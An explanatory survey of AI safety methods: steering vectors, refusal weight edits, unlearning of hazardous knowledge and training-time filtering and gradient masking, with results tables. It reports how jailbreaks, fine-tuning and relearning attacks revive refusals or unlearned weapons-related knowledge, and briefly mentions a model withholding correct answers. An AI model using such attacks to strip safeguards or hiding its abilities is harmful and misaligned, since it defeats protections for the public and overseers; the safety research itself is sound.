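A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. To build one for sycophancy, they collect pairs of texts that differ in that trait and as little else as possible, such as a flattering and a frank answer to the same question. They run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token in one layer. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, write the standard calculation as:

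dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), and v = d̄ / ‖d̄‖

Here xᵢ⁺ is the text in pair i with the trait, xᵢ⁻ is the text without it, and d̄ is the average of the differences. Averaging cancels much of what varies from pair to pair and keeps what the texts with the trait have in common. While the model writes its answer, the developers change its activations at every new token:

h′ = h + c × v

A positive strength c increases the trait, and a negative one reduces it. Developers usually choose the layer and strength by trial and error, keeping the layer where steering has the most effect.

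Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 6) for flattering answers and (2, 2) for frank ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector v is (0.6, 0.8). The projection h · v measures how far an activation vector h points in the flattering direction. It is 7.8 for the flattering average and 2.8 for the frank one.

During a new answer, the model's activations are (5, 5), so their projection onto v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Steering with c = −4 changes the activations to (5, 5) − (2.4, 3.2) = (2.6, 1.8). This lowers the projection to 3, close to the frank average, and doesn't change the part of the activations at right angles to v.

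The step in this example can also have side effects. If the model represents refusal along (0, 1), the step lowers the refusal component from 5 to 1.8, although nobody meant to change how the model refuses. As with key-value edits to facts, the size of the side effect depends on how much the directions overlap.

Adding a fixed amount also moves activations that needed no correction. A frank answer with a projection of 2.8 would end up at −1.2. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, avoid this by removing the existing projection before adding the amount they want. They use steering to audit models rather than correct them. For example, they vary a model's internal representation of gender and check whether its credit decisions change. This often revealed bias that changing the words of the application had missed.

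### Truthfulness in 2023

Inference-time intervention (ITI) is an influential early method meant to make models more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the model, LLaMA-7B, scored only about 30% on a combined measure of truthful and informative answers. Its activations apparently contained information about truth that it did not use in its answers.

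Li and colleagues therefore picked the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The score rose with the strength of the shift up to a point and then fell, because a strongly steered model answered more and more questions with "I have no comment". That reply is never false, so it would have scored well on truthfulness alone. Putting a few example questions and answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt worked better than ITI (49.5% against 43.5%), though combining the two reached 51.4%.

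The truthfulness directions also improved accuracy on other questions, but the gains were small. Without further tuning, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on a trivia test. Li and colleagues do not claim that the method comes close to guaranteeing truthful answers.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

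Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, extend this approach to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated process can build a persona vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then monitor the projection of the model's activations onto the vector for signs of the trait, or subtract the vector while the model runs.

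Developers can also use the vector to stop a model from acquiring the trait. In preventative steering, they add the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In the example above, fine-tuning on data full of flattery might raise the model's projection from 3 to 7. Without steering, the weights have to change enough to supply the extra 4. If the vector supplies it instead, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the projection returns to 3 when the developers remove the vector.

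In practice, the prevention is only partial. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, their measure of the trait rose to 89–100%. The table gives the results at the highest steering strength they tried, along with the success rate of HarmBench attacks.

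| Trait and model | Trait left with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

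Steering against hallucination changed how often the models complied with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This is probably because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and steering prevented some of that damage. The side effect was welcome in this case, but a developer who measured only hallucination would have missed it.

The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and depended on the test. On the largest model, results on HarmBench did not change and results on a second benchmark improved slightly, but compliance with a third set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. The models' general knowledge and coherence barely changed in any of these experiments, so the usual checks for damage would not have revealed the side effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the small differences unreliable.

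### Whether the effect is specific to the trait

Researchers usually compare a steering vector's effect with that of random directions, because a change in behaviour alone doesn't prove that the vector represents the trait it is named after. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness directions raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it to only 31.2%.

SteerCheck, an audit that Luo and colleagues published in August 2026, applies a stricter version of this test. They built an anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 other directions. They scaled every direction to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence. A third of the 960 were fully random, and another third lay within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most. For the rest, they randomly flipped the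 sign of each difference dᵢ before averaging, which was meant to remove the link with sycophancy but leave the rest of the construction unchanged.

The fully random directions had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so about a quarter of the change required no information about sycophancy. The real vector outperformed all of them, and reversing it reversed the effect. But directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, had 73% of its effect. The evidence therefore supports a broad region of useful directions more than a single "anti-sycophancy" direction.

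The vector failed the full test, which required it to beat all three groups both on average and on the items where it helped least. Four of the 320 sign-flipped directions had a larger average effect, and on the items where the vector helped least, it did no better than any group. But all four directions had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as proof that the vector isn't specific. Vectors that switch a model from English to French passed the test in two models, so it is possible to pass.

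In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested what the vector changes. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user gets the fact wrong and one in which the user gets it right. They scored two models on their choice between complete answers and on the probability of a correct continuation, which gave four scores for each type of prompt. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but worsened three of them when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector makes a model contradict people rather than correct them. A sycophancy test normally includes only mistaken users, so it would show an improvement whether steering made the model correct people or only contradict them.

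When people rated freely written answers, they found that DeepSeek-V2-Lite with steering stated the correct fact 17.2 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and did not get significantly worse when the user was right. Qwen3-14B hardly changed, although the probability-based scores had favoured it. Neither kind of measurement is therefore a safe substitute for the other.

### Side effects grow with strength

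*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 ways of making two small Gemma models express a chosen concept, and measures the effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety. Stronger steering generally made the concept more prominent and the side effects worse. Some methods had a larger effect than a well-written prompt, but all of those also had more side effects. Most of the concepts were unrelated to safety, so the comparison may not hold for traits that a prompt cannot reliably suppress. Even so, the results mean that anyone proposing to steer a model should explain why a prompt would not be enough.

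Side effects can also grow when the inputs change. The difference-of-means method made the concept about equally prominent in English and in four other languages. But on a scale from 0 to 2, relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. A developer who tuned the strength on English prompts would underestimate the loss of relevance in other languages.

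A steering vector's effect also varies between inputs, which averages hide. The review in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering has a strong effect on some prompts, but has no effect or the opposite effect on others. This matters more for safety than for style, because the few inputs where steering has the opposite effect may be the dangerous ones.

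Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the side effects of steering. Steering towards refusal also makes a model reject many harmless requests, so *FineSteer* (2026) steers only when an input seems to need it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) builds the steering vector with added examples of behaviour that should stay the same. Vectors for unrelated traits can make jailbreaks more successful, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) trains a correction that removes much of this effect with little further loss of ability. All three methods depend on someone anticipating the side effect.

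### Editing refusals into the weights

Developers can also change behaviour by editing weights. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts MEMIT, the method for inserting many facts at once, to make models refuse harmful requests. It treats each harmful concept much like the subject of a fact, with a refusal as the "answer". GPT-4o first picks out the word that carries the harmful intent, such as "hack". EVA then computes a key and a value for that word much as ROME does for a subject, but the value must make the model refuse while barely changing its responses to harmless prompts. MEMIT's formula writes the pair into the MLP weights of several layers.

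Wang and colleagues tested five text models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. They first reused attacks designed for the unedited models, then generated new ones against the edited models. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10.

| Model | Attack success before editing | After editing, old attacks | After editing, new attacks | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
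|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 | 8.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89 | 6.31 |

These are large reductions for an edit that took about 24 minutes on one GPU. On Vicuna, circuit breakers reduced successful attacks almost as much, to 7.3%, but lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.25. EVA also lowered MT-Bench scores on four of the five models. The new attacks on Qwen succeeded about nine times as often as the old ones, so the first set of results overstated the protection.

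The edit seems to give the model a fairly crude tendency to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 0.75% of the time when Wang and colleagues aimed for one stock refusal, and 21.25% of the time when they aimed for refusals that explained what was wrong with each request. If words such as "hack" trigger the refusal, the model might also refuse someone who asks how to protect an account from hackers. The general tests in the study cover skills such as summarising and arithmetic, and were not designed to detect this.

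Small changes to an edit can also greatly reduce a model's general ability. In InternVL3.5-8B, a model that accepts images, editing the key for one image token cut attack success from 48% to 3% and left a general ability score at about 69. Editing a second token's key as well cut attack success to 1% but lowered the score to 45.4, and editing a third lowered it to 19.7.

### Temporary and lasting changes

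Developers can switch a steering vector off, adjust its strength or use it only for some requests. This makes steering convenient for experiments such as suppressing evaluation awareness during a test. It also means that the protection lasts only while whoever runs the model keeps applying the vector, and someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

A weight edit stays with every copy of the model, but it doesn't necessarily change the model more deeply than steering does. ITI adds the same vector at every token, so Li and colleagues could write it into the model's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. The edited model behaves just like the steered one, and anyone who knew the vector could subtract it. EVA's edits are harder to separate from the rest of the weights, but Wang and colleagues attacked them only through prompts and images, so their results don't show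 whether the edits would survive further fine-tuning. Steering and weight editing both require white-box access, and anyone who has it can use the same methods to weaken a model's refusals.

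## Unlearning dangerous knowledge after training

A model taught to refuse, whether by fine-tuning or by editing its weights, still has the dangerous knowledge it refuses to share. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that even a jailbroken model could not reveal it.

### Unlearning for privacy and for safety

Researchers first proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). If a patient asks a company to delete a medical record, for example, unlearning should ideally make the company's model behave as if it had been retrained from scratch without that record.

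Unlearning for safety requires developers to remove a whole area of knowledge, because deleting one virology paper achieves little if the model learned the same method from ten others. Developers usually have only a sample of the texts the model learned it from. According to the interim report, unlearning should ideally withstand deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning, but current methods often fail to do so.

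Developers could filter dangerous text out of the training data instead, but for an existing model that would mean repeating pretraining.

### How WMDP measures hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used test of unlearning for safety. The public version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that about 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

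A public exam on building weapons could help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is close to or is part of the dangerous knowledge. The experts who wrote the questions also removed those they considered too sensitive, and Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

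A model that scores badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge that a weapon maker would need, if it isn't withholding correct answers. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Ordinary training makes a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on a forget set, a collection of texts about whatever the model should unlearn:

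minimise over θ: average of log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. A logarithm has no lower limit, so this loss can always fall further. Halving the probability of a text lowers the loss by the same amount whether the text was likely or already almost impossible. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped producing the text, and eventually wrecks the model's other abilities. Researchers usually add a retain term, which trains the model on harmless text at the same time, but training still keeps lowering the probability of the texts in the forget set.

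*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses this by adapting direct preference optimisation. It treats each text in the forget set as a rejected response, with no preferred response to put in its place. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, the method minimises:

average of (2 / β) × log(1 + r^β)

This loss approaches zero as r does, so further reductions in r lower it less and less. The gradient for each text is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This multiplier starts at 1 and, if β = 1, falls to about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable.

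Both objectives depend only on the probability the model assigns to certain texts. Like RLHF, they reward a model equally for losing the knowledge and for learning not to express it.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model's activations instead of its outputs. Its loss has two terms:

forget loss = average of ‖h(x_f) − c × u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

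total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here x_f is dangerous text, x_r is harmless text, and h and h₀ are the activations of the new and original models at one chosen layer. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The forget loss replaces the activations on dangerous text with ones that later layers can't use, while the retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text as they were.

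Li, Pan and colleagues describe a version called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which calculates the direction instead of choosing it at random. They told the original model that it was a novice in a dangerous subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. CUT shifts the original activations along the resulting vector. The forget set contained biology papers and passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the harmless text came from Wikipedia. The table gives their results for CUT.

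| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

Both models' scores fell nearly to the level of guessing, and the models kept most of their general ability. Li, Pan and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr. The best of these reduced its biology score only to 45.2% and lowered its MMLU score more than the newer method did.

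### Telling suppression from removal

A low WMDP score can mean that knowledge was removed or only suppressed, so Li, Pan and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned models. Linear probes trained on the models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. They also attacked Yi-34B with GCG on one question from each subject. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500.

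Neither result shows that the knowledge is gone. A probe can detect only what reaches the activations, which RMU is designed to scramble. In the CUT experiments, training changed only three layers, so whatever the other layers stored remained. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes fail on RMU models that people can still jailbreak.

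They propose a stricter definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and that developers trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which world the model came from. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The definition applies only to facts that a model can't infer from other information it has learned.

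Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, but a relearning test can estimate it. Further training might teach the facts again instead of uncovering them, so Deeb and Roger use facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on 628, and test it on 157 others. Retraining can't teach the model those 157 answers, so if it starts to get them right, the facts must have remained in the model after unlearning.

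They checked both parts of this reasoning. A model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the training birthdays revealed little about the test ones. They also taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, although the knowledge was certainly still in the first half, and retraining quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

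### How much knowledge returns

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, using gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. After unlearning with any of the three, the model could still recover at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining, including historical dates and WMDP questions.

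The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If a model originally scored 60%, it would score about 53% after retraining. Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so the model would have recovered about 79% of its knowledge.

Stronger unlearning severely damaged the model without removing most of the targeted knowledge. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

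Knowledge that the researchers added by fine-tuning was easier to unlearn. On the invented birthdays, less than 35% of the accuracy came back after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, though the recovery rate for RMU was still high. Tests that plant facts in a model and then remove them can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report that fine-tuning on 10 examples unrelated to the dangerous subject could recover most of the hazardous capabilities of models edited with RMU. So little training must have uncovered knowledge that was still there, as in the relearning tests of LAT. Removing particular directions from the activations had a similar effect. Jailbreaks that earlier work had found ineffective against unlearned models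 also succeeded when the researchers applied them carefully.

Relearning tests give much stronger evidence when they bring knowledge back than when they don't, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

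### Training against the attacker's fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends adversarial training from hostile prompts to hostile fine-tuning. It uses meta-learning, in which a model trains on the results of other training runs. In each round, developers fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how much dangerous ability the copy regains, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would restore less of it. A retain term in the training objective helps preserve the model's general ability.

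As with adversarial training on prompts, protection against attacks that were not simulated depends on generalisation. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own paper found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole network. They did not test TAR, but they tested RepNoise, another method meant to resist fine-tuning. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the protected model recovered as much accuracy as the original model reached with the same kind of training.

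Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) doesn't simulate a whole attack. It looks for weights where the unlearning loss stays low even after a small change in any direction:

minimise over θ: maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

Here δ is a disturbance to the weights and ρ is its maximum length. The weights end up in a flat region of the loss. If moving the weights a distance d raises the loss by 100d², a step of 0.1 raises it by 1. In a flatter region where the loss rises by d², the same step raises it by only 0.01. Fine-tuning would then have to move the weights further to undo the unlearning. But an attacker can keep training, so a flat region delays relearning more than it prevents it.

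### Minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They used principal component analysis to sort the directions in a model's activations by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changes those. Relearning then often reverses more than 90% of the change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of a change that relearning reverses along component k:

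share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−s × σₖ² × T)

σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and s is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the rest. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers towards right angles to their original values. They also used collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an existing technique that filters common directions out of each weight update.

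The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Xiao and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on 80% of the forget set for 100 passes and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | | 57.6% | |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0% | 69.0% | 25.1% | 57.0% |
| Gradient ascent with SAM | 29.3% | 62.4% | 27.4% | 57.7% |
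| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with SAM | 27.2% | 49.0% | 28.3% | 53.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 25.9% | 31.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combinations resisted relearning far better than RMU, with little loss of general ability. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU lowered MMLU by less than a point, while RMU lowered it by 12 to 20 points in these experiments. Most of the improvement came from combining MLP Breaking with CIR. Adding only MCU to RMU barely helped, and on cybersecurity, adding SAM to MLP Breaking with CIR helped more than adding MCU.

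The test sets were also small. The biology set has 144 questions, so the held-out fifth has about 29, and each question is worth about 3.4 percentage points. MCU's advantage over MLP Breaking with CIR alone was 3.3 points, or about one question. MCU also lowered the relearned scores on both subjects in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, so the advantage is less likely to be due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues then tested an attack that retrains the unlearned model to match the original model's activations. MCU resisted it well, scoring 28.0% on biology and 28.7% on cybersecurity after relearning, though the attack requires the original model, and anyone who has that model has little need for the attack. They did not test jailbreaks or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and can revive unlearned knowledge. Their formula describes how slowly relearning reverses a change,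 so it does not show that the knowledge is gone.

### Spurious suppressors

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* that unlearning often leaves unchanged the weights that produce a dangerous answer and turns previously inactive weights into suppressors. A little retraining disturbs the suppressors, and the answer comes back.

The unlearning method FDCU multiplies each weight by the gradient of the dangerous answer's log probability to estimate whether the weight promotes that answer. If it doesn't, a mask shrinks the unlearning update to that weight to about 5% of its normal size. This should force training to weaken the weights that do promote the answer. A second mask protects weights that matter for general ability.

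On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FDCU reduced WMDP accuracy to 31.9% on biology and 27.3% on cybersecurity, and retraining raised these scores only to 32.5% and 27.4%. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent instead, retraining raised accuracy from 37.6% to 52.4% on biology and from 35.4% to 59.6% on cybersecurity. However, CIR ended within about a point of FDCU on both subjects, at 33.4% and 27.1%, without targeting suppressors.

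The retraining was also much lighter than in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Li, Li and colleagues used 20% of the forget set, made three passes over it, and trained only a small set of added weights. With CIR, the cybersecurity score didn't rise in their test, but it rose by 17 points in the heavier test on a closely related model. FDCU's near-perfect resistance may therefore reflect a weak attack.

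Another experiment supports the idea of suppressors more directly. Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to stop giving harmful answers, with and without the mask that blocks suppressors. After retraining, the refusal rate fell from 91.0% to 88.6% with the mask and from 90.5% to 81.2% without it. CIR again did about as well as the mask, with a fall from 90.5% to 89.5%. But the measure is crude, because they counted any response as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases, including "However".

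The two explanations may be compatible, since one describes activations and the other describes weights. Neither paper tests its explanation against the other.

### Whether relearning is a fair test

One could object that a relearning test is unfair to unlearning methods because it lets the attacker retrain the model, while most people use commercial models through an interface and cannot do so. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge, since suppressing it would be enough if the suppression held for every prompt.

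Nobody can test a model on every prompt. Removing dangerous knowledge would protect against all prompts, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. If relearning shows that the knowledge is still there, the model may be safe to serve through an interface, but the evidence for its safety is then the same kind as for refusal training, namely tests on a limited set of prompts. Łucki and colleagues' jailbreaks are a reason not to assume that unlearning protects better than refusal training, even when users can reach the model only through an interface.

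Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue that suppression can stop casual users but not someone who searches systematically for jailbreaks. They set true forgetting as the minimum standard for hazardous knowledge, meaning that the model must be equivalent to one retrained without the dangerous data. None of the methods they survey meets this standard.

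The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Many people fine-tune them for harmless reasons, and even training on unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. The objection also doesn't apply once someone has stolen a secret model's weights, because the thief can retrain the model and the developer can't patch the stolen copy. An interface-only defence therefore depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

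Some companies also let customers fine-tune models through an interface. These companies still hold the weights, so they can repeat the unlearning before serving a customer's version, as Li, Pan and colleagues suggest.

### Knowledge that is both dangerous and useful

Even complete removal would have a drawback, because much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines or defend computer networks. CUT left Zephyr's scores on college biology and college computer science largely intact, but greatly reduced its scores on virology and computer security, including introductory material. This is easy to miss in an overall MMLU score. MMLU has nearly 60 subjects, so if they had equal weight, losing 40 points in one would lower the average by only about 0.7.

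Part of the problem is that developers have to show the model what to keep. Text from Wikipedia does little to show it where ordinary virology ends and dangerous virology begins. Li, Pan and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to show the model what to keep, but CUT worked better without them, because training on material so close to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage.

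One proposal is to give ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. This would preserve useful knowledge for people who need it, but the developer would have to keep the original model and protect its weights from theft.

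## Training models so that knowledge can be cut out or never enters

Unlearning starts with a trained model, so it has to deal with dangerous knowledge wherever training has put it. Developers can avoid this problem by removing dangerous text from the training data, or by confining what the model learns from that text during training to weights that they later delete.

### Filtering the training data

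O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Each model saw 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. Llama 3.3 70B compiled it from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of the listed terms stays in the training data.
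2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as probably hazardous.

The keyword check cleared 91.58% of pretraining documents, so the classifier only had to process the rest and used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much, so during the main part of pretraining they skipped the classifier and removed all 8.42% of documents that the keyword list flagged. They used the classifier only for one model's last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

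The filtered models had little of the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breakers or latent adversarial training. However, even the unfiltered model was fairly weak, because the researchers stopped training it when it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

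Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous knowledge that someone puts in its prompt. If a search tool finds a paper on modifying viruses, a filtered model can read and apply it. Circuit breakers helped because they react to harmful content wherever it comes from. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt.

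### The cost of labelling errors

Filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision).

Suppose 1 million of the 100 million documents in a corpus are hazardous. A classifier with these scores would catch 980,000 of them and miss 20,000. It would also flag about 1.25 million harmless documents, so the developers would remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues attribute the removal of over 8% of the training data to this low precision, but O'Brien and colleagues removed that much with the keyword list alone.

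A stricter threshold would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues expect those misses to matter more as models improve, because larger models learn more from each example. A model might therefore acquire a dangerous capability from the few documents the filter missed.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the dangerous text in the training data but lets developers choose which part of the network learns from it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, where a value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it.

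In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories. They aimed to remove whatever it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, steered learning from words in those stories towards the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. A few steps of training on the other stories repaired the damage from the deletion.

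Filtering was the gold standard when the researchers labelled all the forest stories, but gradient routing removed the knowledge better when they labelled only some. They attribute this to absorption, in which routing a narrow set of examples also draws related knowledge into the chosen part of the network. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations of a 303-million-parameter model. That number also came to represent unrouted words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

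### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is a stricter form of gradient routing. Developers first reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the dangerous subject. They then sort the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

| Training text | What happens when the model reads it | Which weights it changes |
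|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | The whole network runs, but training sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | The reserved weights are switched off | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Training proceeds normally | Both |

For a weight θᵢ, the update on example x is:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × mᵢ(x) × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, η is the size of the training step, and mᵢ(x) is the mask, which is 0 for ordinary weights when x is labelled dangerous and 1 otherwise. Switching off the reserved weights on harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, developers set every reserved weight to zero, which deletes what those weights had learned.

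SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. Cloud and colleagues had instead masked gradients as they passed backwards through the activations. Their method changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts training, and it still lets dangerous text update some ordinary weights.

### How unlabelled examples are absorbed

A simplified case shows why a missed document does less harm under SGTM than under filtering. Suppose a model's prediction on a dangerous topic is a + b, where a is an ordinary weight and b is a reserved one. The right answer is 10, and the model starts with a = 2 and b = 0. Labelled dangerous examples can change only b, so training on them raises b to 8.

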